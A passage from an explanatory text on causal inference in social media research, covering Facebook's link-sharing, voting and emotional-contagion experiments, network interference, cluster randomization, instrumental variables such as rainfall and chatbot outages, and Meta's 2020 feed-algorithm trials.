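Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used data from this experiment to measure how wrong an estimate would have been without randomization. They kept the cases in which people had seen a friend's link, but replaced the randomized comparison group with 677 million cases in which people had not seen a link for ordinary reasons, such as having no friend who shared it. The exposed group was the same either way, so any error had to come from the new comparison group.

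In these data, people shared 0.130% of the links they saw and 0.019% of the links the experiment hid, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. In the ordinary comparison group the rate was only 0.0046%, presumably because people whose friends don't share a link tend not to care about its subject. The naive estimate was therefore 28.5 times as likely, which is 320% too high.

The same error looks much smaller in percentage points. The naive estimate of the effect is 0.126 points and the experimental estimate is 0.111, a difference of 13%. Hardly anyone shares a link without seeing it, so even a badly chosen comparison group can't be far off in absolute terms. This limit doesn't apply to political beliefs, which many people would hold anyway.

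To improve the comparison, Eckles and Bakshy used propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person would be exposed, given her recorded characteristics X:

e(X) = P(exposed | X)

Researchers estimate this probability from the data and then compare exposed and unexposed people with similar scores. This is easier than finding two people who match on thousands of characteristics. If X includes everything that affects both exposure and the outcome, exposure is as good as random among people with the same score. The comparison also requires both exposed and unexposed people at each score.

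Suppose a newspaper has 1,000 devoted readers on a platform, each with a 50% chance of seeing a friend share a certain article. Another 20,000 users each have a 5% chance. Seeing the article has no effect on anyone, and 2% of devoted readers and 0.1% of the others will share it regardless. The exposed group then consists of 500 devoted readers and 1,000 others, and 0.73% of them share the article. The unexposed group consists of 500 devoted readers and 19,000 others, and only 0.15% of them share it. Exposure seems to multiply sharing by about five, but the difference disappears if we compare exposed and unexposed users separately among devoted readers and among the others. Eckles and Bakshy made the same kind of comparison within many narrow bands of scores, estimated separately for each website.

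The results depended heavily on which characteristics they included.

| Adjusted for | Estimated effect of exposure on sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | about 22 times | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 times | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 times | 71% |
| Age, gender, general activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 29% |
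| All of the above | 7.4 times | 10% |
| Experiment | 6.8 times | |

Adjusting for age and gender removed little more than a quarter of the error. Adjusting for the basic characteristics and how often a person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months removed 91%. Using all 3,719 variables removed 97%, and the remaining difference from the experiment was not statistically significant.

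Observational methods succeeded here because the records captured most of what mattered, although Shalizi and Thomas proved that unrecorded traits can always spoil such an estimate. The methods did less well for websites that few users had shared from before the experiment. They all overestimated the effect for these sites by similar amounts, because there was little past sharing to adjust for. The overall result looks good partly because the most popular tenth of websites accounted for more than 58% of exposures.

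### Matching without an experiment to check against

Years earlier, *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) had used propensity scores to study the spread of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. This is the instant-messaging study from the previous section that matched users on 46 characteristics. It followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's messaging network for about five months. By the end, the share of adopters among a user's contacts was five times as high for adopters as for other users.

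Aral and his coauthors matched each user who had a friend on Yahoo! Go with a user who was equally likely to have such a friend but didn't. They accounted for where users lived, what phones they had and which kinds of web pages they read, and repeated the matching as these changed. In an early two-week comparison, people with at least one adopting friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as matched users. For people with four or more adopting friends, random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as matching did.

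The paper reports that earlier methods overestimate influence by 300–700%. An estimate three times the correct size appears to count as a 300% overestimate here, but Eckles and Bakshy would call it 200%, so the two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable. The paper also attributes just over half of the adoption among people whose friends had adopted to homophily, leaving at most 49.8% for influence.

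Aral and colleagues call that figure an upper bound because friends may also be alike in ways that the 46 characteristics missed. They had no experiment to compare it with, so we don't know how far it is above the true figure. The later results from Facebook suggest that the gap could be large. Adjustment failed there for new websites, and Yahoo! Go was also new, so nobody had a history of using it. However, Aral and colleagues did have detailed records of related interests, including how much news people read.

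*Close Enough?* (2022) compares observational and randomized estimates of lift, the percentage by which an ad raises an outcome such as purchases, across 1,673 Facebook advertising campaigns. Even with rich data and a machine-learning method, the median gap between the two estimates was 115 percentage points for the outcomes furthest from a purchase and 57 points for those closest to one. The paper concludes that its data and models could not consistently correct for how the platform chose who saw the ads. Recommenders also select who sees each item, so observational studies of them may have the same problem.

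### Why beliefs are harder than links

The most useful variable in the link study, past sharing from a website, was nearly the same as the outcome it predicted, future sharing from that website. For beliefs, the equivalent would be what each person believed before seeing the content. Platforms record every share automatically, but they have to ask users what they believe or guess it from their behavior.

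Behavior is an imperfect measure of beliefs, because someone may share an article to mock it, and many people with strong opinions never share anything. A survey before exposure can measure beliefs more directly, but it usually covers only thousands of people and a handful of questions, and the answers also contain errors.

Some beliefs also have no history to record, such as belief in a new rumor about a candidate. Older attitudes toward the candidate's party would help predict who believes the rumor, much as sharing from other websites helped predict sharing from a given one. But on Facebook, data on sharing from other websites were a poor substitute for data on the website itself, and left an overestimate of 71%.

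The time scales also differ, since a person decides whether to share a link within hours or days of seeing it, while a political outlook may develop over years. Eckles and Bakshy make a similar point about obesity, which presumably reflects many separate habits over a long period. They warn that their result does not validate every study that adjusts for past behavior. But their success does show that a study of beliefs should try hardest to collect repeated measurements of the same belief, beginning before the exposure.

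### A message on Election Day

The voting experiment took place on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided all American adults who opened Facebook that day into three groups:

- About 60.1 million people got a "social message" at the top of their feed. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a tool for finding their polling place, and had an "I Voted" button and a count of users who had clicked it. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked.
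- About 611,000 people got an "informational message", which was the same except that it had no faces.
- About 613,000 people got no message.

The researchers then matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the social message than among those who got no message (standard error 0.17, p = 0.02). The estimated effect of the informational message was 0.00 points, though its standard error of 0.28 means a modest effect is possible. Turnout was also 0.39 points higher with the social message than with the informational one, so the friends' faces probably mattered.

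The faces raised the share of people who publicly said they had voted by clicking "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%, an increase about five times as large as their effect on actual voting. A study that relied on people's own reports could have badly overestimated how many votes the message produced.

Bond and colleagues next looked at the friends of people who got the message. The messages were assigned at random, so homophily can't explain a difference in those friends' turnout. The researchers defined close friends as the 20% of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook, which gave the average user about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who got the social message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect.

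To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers used a computer simulation to reassign the messages at random many times, leaving the network and everyone's votes unchanged. Of the resulting estimates, 95% lay between −0.181 and 0.174. The actual estimate is slightly outside this range. The researchers also called their cutoff for close friends arbitrary, and it includes exactly the two tenths of friendships in which the effect on turnout could be distinguished from chance. That could make the estimate somewhat too high.

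Bond and colleagues estimated from these effects that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through its effects on close friends. The 280,000 figure is much less certain than the finding that the message had some effect, because it comes from multiplying a small, uncertain effect by a very large number of friendships.

### The 2012 replication

Much of the same team repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) separated the banner at the top of the feed from the stories within the feed about friends who had said they were voting, which the first experiment had combined. They assigned 96% of users to get both, 2% only the banner, 1% only the stories and 1% neither.

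Among 15.1 million users matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% for people assigned to both and 73.91% for people assigned to neither. The 0.17-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40), but adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised it to 0.24 points, which was just significant (0.03 to 0.44). Adjusting for past behavior serves a different purpose here than in the link study, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable and the adjustment only reduces the remaining noise.

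Facebook's mobile app accidentally sent Election Day notifications to some people in the banner group, which led some of them to open Facebook when they otherwise wouldn't have. As a result, the people who logged in were no longer comparable across the banner and no-banner groups, and they differed in age. Comparing only those who logged in, as the 2010 study had done, would have reintroduced self-selection. Jones and colleagues instead reported the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to each group whether or not they logged in. Rescaled to people who logged in that day, the effect is about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 figure.

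Each close friend assigned the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, which is outside the range of −0.09 to 0.07 that contained 99% of the estimates from simulated reassignments. Friends' assignment to the feed stories had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced 90,000 additional votes directly and 180,000 through friends. The replication defined close friends more narrowly than the original study, with about five per person, so it is stronger evidence that an effect on friends exists than of how large the effect is.

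### When other people's assignments matter

If a message to Joey can change whether Ian votes, the 0.39-point effect becomes harder to interpret. In the first section, we gave each person just two potential outcomes, which works only if nobody else's assignment matters. With interference, Ian's outcome depends on everyone's assignment. Even if only his own assignment and those of ten close friends matter, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations, and each could lead to a different outcome.

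We can write Ian's outcome as Yᵢ(z), where z lists everyone's assignments. A company or regulator deciding whether to allow the message would usually want to know the average over all users of

Yᵢ(everyone gets it) − Yᵢ(no one gets it)

Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, cite the voting experiment as an example of research with this goal. Nobody can observe both quantities, because there is only one network and one Election Day.

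Ogburn distinguishes interference from the closely related idea of contagion. Interference means that Joey's message affects Ian's vote, and one way it can arise is through contagion, in which Joey's own vote affects Ian's. She also points out that studies of pairs of friends often leave the effect they estimate undefined, because Ian's outcome "if Joey votes" has no single value when it also depends on what Ian's other friends do.

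A simplified version of the voting experiment shows what can go wrong. Suppose turnout would be 50% without any messages. Getting the message raises a person's chance of voting by 0.4 percentage points, and each close friend who gets it adds another 0.1 points. If everyone has ten close friends and everyone gets the message, turnout is 50 + 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 51.4%, so the full effect is 1.4 points.

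Now suppose a researcher gives the message to a random half of users. People in both halves have, on average, five close friends who got the message, which adds 0.5 points to everyone's chance of voting. Turnout is 50.9% among those who got the message and 50.5% among those who didn't. The difference is 0.4 points, and the other 1.0 point is missing from the comparison because friends' messages raised turnout equally in both groups.

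Increasing the share of people who get the message doesn't help us estimate what turnout would have been in a country without it. In the real 2010 experiment, 98% of users got the social message, so nearly all the friends of people in the control group had seen it. The difference of 0.39 points is therefore roughly what a person's own message added when almost all of her friends had one too.

The link experiment had a similar design. Facebook hid so few person-link pairs that each link still reached more than 99% of its potential audience. The experiment therefore measured the effect of hiding one link from one person while the rest of Facebook worked as usual, not the effect of removing all links from everyone's feed.

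Interference can make an effect look too large or too small. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a food-delivery app testing a feature that makes people order faster. If users with the feature take the available drivers, the other users have to wait, and the feature seems better than it is. For social media, however, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that ignoring interference probably pushes estimates of effects on individuals toward zero. A recommender can also carry effects between strangers if it learns from one group's clicks and changes what it shows the other.

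### Randomizing groups of friends together

One remedy is to assign friends to the same condition. In cluster randomization, researchers divide the network into groups with many ties inside and few between them, then flip a coin to assign each group. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) developed this approach for large social networks. Suppose, in the voting example, that eight of each person's ten close friends are in her cluster. If her cluster gets the message, those eight friends get it, along with an average of one of the other two. If her cluster doesn't get the message, an average of only one of her ten close friends does.

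| Design | Turnout with the message | Turnout without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compared with no one | 51.4% | 50.0% | 1.4 points |
| Half of individuals | 50.9% | 50.5% | 0.4 points |
| Half of clusters | 51.3% | 50.1% | 1.2 points |

Cluster randomization recovers most of the full effect. It misses the rest because any division of a real social network into clusters leaves some people with close friends in other clusters.

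The price is precision. People in the same cluster tend to vote alike, so adding another member tells us less than adding a stranger would. Ogburn gives a general formula for how many independent people a sample of connected people is worth. If every cluster has m members, and the outcomes of any two members have correlation ρ, a sample of n people is worth

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a million people in clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 91,000. Homophily adds to this cost, because it makes members of a cluster more alike.

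Whether clustering's reduction in bias is worth the added noise depends on the network and the intervention. In simulations by Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, clustering helped most when people had tightly knit groups of friends and strongly influenced one another. Because the benefit is uncertain, Karrer and colleagues ran individual and cluster randomization side by side at Facebook. Without interference, people who get a new feature should behave the same whether the company assigned it to them individually or to their whole cluster. In the voting example, turnout among people with the message is 50.9% under one design and 51.3% under the other because of interference. Karrer and colleagues found substantial interference in a number of Facebook's experiments, but they also warn that the noise clustering adds can outweigh the bias it removes. Cluster randomization is still an established method,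 and *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) cites its use at Meta and LinkedIn.

### Encouraging a person's friends

Clustering measures the total effect of a change, including the effects friends have on each other. To study the effects between friends, researchers can instead randomly encourage the friends to act. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, studied whether people post more on Facebook when their friends respond with likes and comments. Since they couldn't require friends to respond, they made responding slightly easier.

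For three weeks in 2012, Facebook randomly varied how the posts of 48.9 million users looked to their friends. Some users' friends saw an open comment box under each post, while other users' friends had to click to open it. Facebook also varied whether friends saw existing comments in full or only a count of them. These changes increased the likes and comments that users received by 0.2% to 1.3%, depending on the version.

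The random change in appearance serves as an instrument. Dividing its effect on users' own posting by its effect on the responses they receive gives an estimate of how responses affect posting. Receiving 10% more responses led people to post about 0.7% more and to give others 1.1% more likes and 1.1% more comments, so an increase in responses can spread.

The calculation relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the nudge affects the user only by changing how much her friends respond. This is plausible because the change was tiny and applied only to what her friends saw. The assumption is less plausible in the voting experiment. In 2010, the message raised a person's own turnout by 0.39 percentage points and each close friend's by 0.224. If it affected friends only by getting the person to vote, dividing 0.224 by 0.39 would imply that each extra voter caused more than half a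 vote from each of about ten close friends, which is hard to believe. The message probably also worked through people who would have voted anyway, for instance when their friends saw that they had clicked the button.

The method also estimates only the effect of responses that depend on a small change in the interface, and a long comment from an old friend may matter more. It needs enormous samples because the nudges are weak. It also assumes that other kinds of interference are small, although the effect on posting remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for a substantial amount.

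Eckles and colleagues also compared their results with an ordinary regression on the same users. The regression's estimates were 317% to 498% higher for posting and for responding to others, but 36% lower for replying to comments on one's own posts and 68% lower for liking those comments. Part of the difference may arise because the two methods average over different people and different responses. Even so, the results undermine Aral and colleagues' proposal that an observational estimate can serve as a safe upper bound on influence.

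## Rainfall as a natural experiment on moods and running

Facebook could study how likes and comments spread by changing its own comment boxes. Outside researchers can't do this, but some have used rainfall instead. Rain falls regardless of people's moods, and it often falls on one friend but not another.

In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain to study whether moods spread between Facebook friends. Homophily or shared surroundings could make friends' moods match even if moods don't spread. But suppose it rains on Joey in Seattle while his friend Ian has a dry day in Denver. The rain may worsen Joey's mood, but it can't directly affect Ian's. If Ian's posts also tend to be gloomier on such days, Joey's mood has probably affected his.

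The study covered English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities on 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. Software checked each post for positive and negative words. The main analysis kept only the days when a user's own city was dry. Its first stage estimated how rain changed the posts of friends in other cities, allowing for lasting differences between cities and for dates such as holidays. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and raised the number of negative posts by 1.16%. The second stage estimated how users' own posts changed with the part of their friends' mood that the weather predicted. That part comes from the weather, so it excludes whatever drew the friends together.

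Each additional positive post led to an estimated 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.99). Each additional negative post led to an estimated 1.29 more negative posts (1.19 to 1.38). By the same estimates, a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts there and about 700 by friends elsewhere. Future weather had no significant effect on friends' current posts, as expected if the method is sound. The results barely changed when the researchers allowed for posts about the weather, so friends weren't just complaining about the rain too.

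Still, the estimates are suspiciously large. If one cheerful post led to 1.75 others, and each of those led to 1.75 more, the number of cheerful posts would keep growing. The 1.75 may already include the later rounds, or the rain may also have affected friends in some way other than through mood.

### Hiding the cheerful posts

Facebook had meanwhile run an experiment on the same question, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For a week in January 2012, in a sample of 689,003 users, the company hid some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of their negative posts from another. Each user in these groups had a fixed chance, between 10% and 90%, of missing any given post of the relevant kind when the feed loaded. Facebook hid a similar number of posts from control groups, without regard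 to emotion.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When negative posts were hidden instead, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. None of these effects was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and his coauthors argued that the effects mattered despite their size, because even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

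The two studies use different units, since the 1.75 figure covers posts by all of a person's friends together, but most of the gap remains after a rough conversion. If the chances of hiding were spread evenly, Facebook hid about half of the positive posts, which would cut their share of the feed from 47% to about 31%, a drop of roughly a third. In Coviello and colleagues' model, people respond to the average of their friends' posts. Their estimate would imply that people's own positive posts should fall by more than half in the experiment, but positive words fell by about 3%.

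Some of this difference may be real, because the studies looked at different changes. Facebook hid posts without changing the moods of the friends who wrote them, and those friends could still express their cheerfulness in private messages or on the phone. Rain changed the friends' moods, and it may have affected them in other ways, for instance by keeping them indoors with time to write to people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what altering a feed does. Neither study measured feelings directly, and a person can write "happy birthday" without feeling happy.

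The experiment caused an outcry when it was published. Facebook had not asked participants for specific consent, and the paper treated their agreement to the site's data policy as sufficient. Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, decided that its ethics board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), defended publishing the paper but worried that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. According to *Emotional Contagion*, an account in the textbook Bit by Bit, some people think companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. If so, outside researchers need natural experiments even more.

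### Who makes whom run farther

Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, applied the same idea to running, a more tangible behavior than word choice. They had five years of data on about 1.1 million people who tracked their runs with digital devices. The devices automatically shared every run with the runner's friends, so runners couldn't choose which runs their friends saw.

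Aral and Nicolaides limited the analysis to pairs of friends in places whose weather was uncorrelated over the relevant days, because weather moves from place to place. Chicago's weather, for example, is typically unrelated to Boston's on the same day but related to Boston's the next day. This left between 600,000 and 1.2 million of the 2.1 million pairs of friends, depending on the analysis.

When friends ran an extra kilometer, a person ran about 0.3 kilometers more that day. When they ran for ten more minutes, the person ran for about three more. The influence faded over the following days. An ordinary regression that controlled for age, sex, weight, country and other characteristics gave about 0.6 kilometers instead of 0.3. Across the four measures of running, such regressions overestimated influence by 72% to 81%. The researchers also checked whether friends' future runs or the runs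 of unconnected people had an effect, and found none.

Influence varied a lot around the average. Less active runners influenced more active ones more strongly than the reverse, perhaps because people want to stay ahead of those just behind them. Men strongly influenced other men, and women moderately influenced both sexes, but men had no detectable influence on women. Active friends from separate social circles also had more influence than the same number from one circle. Some of these differences may reflect attention rather than susceptibility, because the researchers couldn't see who had looked at whose runs.

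The estimate also depends on friends who skip their run when it rains heavily, so we can learn little from it about the influence of friends who run regardless.

### What an instrument has to do

Aral and Nicolaides explain their method through an older study of military service and wages. People who expect low wages are more likely to enlist, so comparing veterans' wages with everyone else's is misleading. But during the Vietnam War, a draft lottery made some men more likely to serve, regardless of their wage prospects. The economist Joshua Angrist used the lottery numbers as an instrument for service.

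An instrument has to meet four conditions. The last column of the table imagines using a chatbot outage to study whether chatbots change beliefs.

| Condition | What it requires | How an outage could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The instrument changes exposure | Users switch to another chatbot within minutes |
| Independence | The instrument is unrelated to other causes of the outcome | Dramatic political news brings a rush of users, which overloads the servers |
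| Exclusion | The instrument affects the outcome only by changing exposure | Reports about the outage change what people think of AI |
| Monotonicity | The instrument doesn't push anyone's exposure the opposite way | The publicity makes some people try a chatbot for the first time |

Let Z be 1 during the outage and 0 otherwise, D be 1 if a person uses a chatbot and 0 if not, and Y be the person's belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect of use is then a ratio:

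(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

Suppose the outage cuts the share of people using the chatbot from 40% to 10%, and the average belief falls by 0.6 points. Dividing 0.6 by the 0.30 drop in use shows that using the chatbot raises the belief by 2 points.

The division works because the outage changes chatbot use for only part of the population. Ten percent use a chatbot even during the outage, 60% wouldn't have used one anyway, and 30% stop because of the outage. If the outage affects beliefs only through chatbot use, it can't change the beliefs of the first two groups. The whole 0.6-point fall in the population average must then come from the 30% who stop, so their beliefs must fall by an average of 2 points (0.6 / 0.3).

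Statisticians call that 30% the compliers, and the 2 points apply only to them. The estimate excludes people who found another chatbot during the outage, who are probably the heaviest users. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) uses the same calculation for a health chatbot that researchers offered to randomly chosen patients, 17.1% of whom used it. Among patients who used it because of the offer, use raised the likelihood of diagnostic testing by 16.1 percentage points, about five times the difference between patients who were offered the chatbot and those who were not. The effect it would have had on the other 83% is unknown.

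Exclusion is usually the hardest condition to defend. Suppose news coverage of the outage lowered the belief by 0.3 points on its own. The chatbot accounts for only half of the 0.6-point fall, so its true effect is 0.3/0.30, or 1 point, rather than the estimated 2. In general, the error equals the effect of the other route divided by the change in use, so a weak instrument magnifies it. If the outage had cut use by only 3 percentage points, the same news coverage would have thrown the estimate off by 10 points. This is a worry for the study of moods, where rain changed friends' posts by barely more than 1%.

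Randomizing access doesn't remove the problem either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer service agents at Alibaba, still has to assume that access to an AI assistant affected the agents' work only through their use of it.

If monotonicity fails, the estimated effect can be smaller than the effect on anyone whose use changes. For example, a ban on a chatbot might make 35% of people stop using it and another 5% start out of curiosity, so use falls by 30 percentage points. If the chatbot raises a belief by 2 points in those who stop and by 8 points in those who start, the ban lowers the average belief by 0.35 × 2 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.3 points. Dividing this by the 0.30 fall in use gives an estimated effect of 1 point.

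Researchers can check relevance by seeing whether exposure changed, and they can look for signs that independence fails, but no test can establish exclusion. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables linked to weather, each of which might be a second route from weather to an outcome. It concludes that many of these routes are strong enough to overturn existing results.

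In the two studies of friends, rain's other effects are less of a problem because the rain fell somewhere else. A flooded street in Seattle doesn't make Ian late for work in Denver. But anything the rain changes for Joey, including how he spends the hours he would have spent outdoors, could still affect Ian through their friendship. The studies are therefore better evidence that friends influence each other than that the influence comes from mood or running alone.

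### Channel numbers, colleges and a festival

Media researchers have found instruments that bear more directly on political beliefs. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the position of Fox News in local cable lineups. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the numbers depended a good deal on chance because Fox News and MSNBC arrived in the mid-1990s, when many cable companies were upgrading their equipment and often gave new channels the next free slot.

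Where Fox News was one standard deviation lower in the lineup, people watched it for about 2.5 minutes more per week. This raised the Republican presidential vote share by an estimated 0.3 percentage points among those whom the position induced to watch. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise. These estimates would be misleading if cable companies gave Fox News a better position in conservative areas. But Martin and Yurukoglu found that the position didn't predict how an area had voted in 1996, before Fox News could have mattered, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had a different lineup, watched Fox News.

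They then built a model in which viewers choose channels that match their views and the channels shift those views. In the model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008. These figures depend heavily on the model, because the instrument can only be used to estimate the effect of watching slightly more or less Fox News.

Facebook's early growth provided another natural experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before admitting the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with student health surveys. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that hadn't. An index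 of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, which they equate to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

Selective colleges got Facebook first, so the order wasn't random. The method allows for lasting differences between colleges but assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at every college. Braghieri and his coauthors also tried versions that don't need this assumption in its basic form, such as comparing students at the same college who were exposed for different lengths of time.

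This design captures the effects students had on each other better than experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave Facebook, because a whole college received the site at once. The estimate measures the effect of Facebook's arrival on everyone at the college and is not divided by the share of students who joined.

For Twitter, the accident was the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where the company advertised in March 2007 and gained many users. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared counties where followers of the festival's account had joined Twitter that month with counties where such followers had joined earlier. The first group still had more Twitter users years later. A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by an estimated 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Survey data suggest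 that the change came from moderates and independents.

The instrument was unrelated to election results before Twitter existed, as far back as 1924. It also had no detectable effect on congressional races. Fujiwara and colleagues take this as evidence of Twitter's influence, since its users wrote more about presidential candidates than congressional ones. Another explanation fits almost as well. Counties whose residents joined Twitter at a festival in 2007 may contain more of the kind of people who later disliked Trump in particular but kept voting for other Republicans. Earlier election results can't rule this out, because Trump wasn't running.

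All three studies estimate the effect of a whole channel or platform. None separates the effect of a recommender's choices from the effect of content people would have found anyway.

### Outages, bans and releases of chatbots

Researchers have used chatbot outages, bans and staggered releases to study grades, programming and petitions, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used such an event to measure people's beliefs.

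*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT's service interruptions as an instrument for how much students relied on it, with their grades as the outcome. Outages are useful instruments because they are frequent and mostly unpredictable. But they are short, and a belief that formed over months of conversations is unlikely to disappear in an afternoon. Even the 0.6-point fall in the invented example would be hard to detect. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher would need to survey about 27,000 people during the outage and as many at another time for an 80% chance of detecting it. The survey would also have to be running when the outage began.

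Italy's ban lasted longer. Its government blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. The same comparison could work for beliefs if regular surveys in those countries had asked about them, but relevance is doubtful because the ban may not have reduced AI use much. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output in Italy fell only briefly, as users found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, stayed available throughout. Exclusion is doubtful too, at least for beliefs about technology, privacy or the government, because a widely reported ban could change those beliefs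 by itself.

A company that releases a feature country by country allows a comparison between users who have it and users who are still waiting. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to study the tool's effect on petitions. A similar delay in releasing a chatbot's new memory or personality could reveal effects on beliefs. However, many companies offer new features to paying customers first, which reintroduces self-selection, and people still waiting can use a competitor's product.

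The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a much bigger change, but it happened almost everywhere at once. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows why relying on that single date can mislead. It repeated its analysis on 66 placebo dates, when nothing relevant had happened. On one of its measures of posting, every placebo date showed a decline, and the estimate for the real launch was within the same range. Someone who looked only at the launch could have attributed to ChatGPT a decline that was already under way.

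*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) comes closer to persuasion. It compares how often people say words that ChatGPT favors with how often they say words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. The paper's most demanding assumption is that ChatGPT has not changed how often people say the second set of words, since it may be shifting language as a whole. Studying beliefs would pose the same difficulty, because people who have never used a chatbot still hear its arguments from friends who have.

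## Meta's 2020 election experiments: switching the feed algorithm off

To isolate the effect of a feed's algorithm, researchers have to change only the algorithm, which usually requires the company's help. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to help a group of outside academics do this. When the first four papers appeared, Meta promised 16 in total in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

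Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and picked the 15 others. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics proposed and selected the research questions, and Meta could refuse one only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy. The academics published their analysis plans before they had the data, and they had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta paid for the studies but not for the academics' work, and it couldn't block any result.

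Meta still had a good deal of influence. It supplied the platform data, made the changes to the feeds and employed some of the co-authors. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But he thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the academics' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

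For the 2020 experiments, Facebook placed invitations at the top of people's feeds. Everyone who took part gave informed consent and could later withdraw, whereas Facebook had not asked for specific consent when it hid emotional posts in 2012. Of 14.6 million users who saw the invitation to the feed experiments, 193,880 (1.3%) consented.

### Three altered feeds

Three trials, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, compared an altered feed with the usual one for about three months around the election.

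Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. They ran the trial on Facebook and with about 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and some spent more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

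Guess also led the second trial, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. Participants saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events, because more of the reshared posts had come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. It is uncertain whether Facebook users in general would lose knowledge in the same way.

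The third trial dealt most directly with echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted posts from friends, Pages and groups that Facebook estimated to share the user's politics. They demoted these posts as strongly as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, the average person with the usual feed saw 267 items, including 143 from like-minded sources. The average person with the altered feed saw 255 items, including 92 from like-minded sources.

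| Facebook feed | Share from like-minded sources | Share from opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
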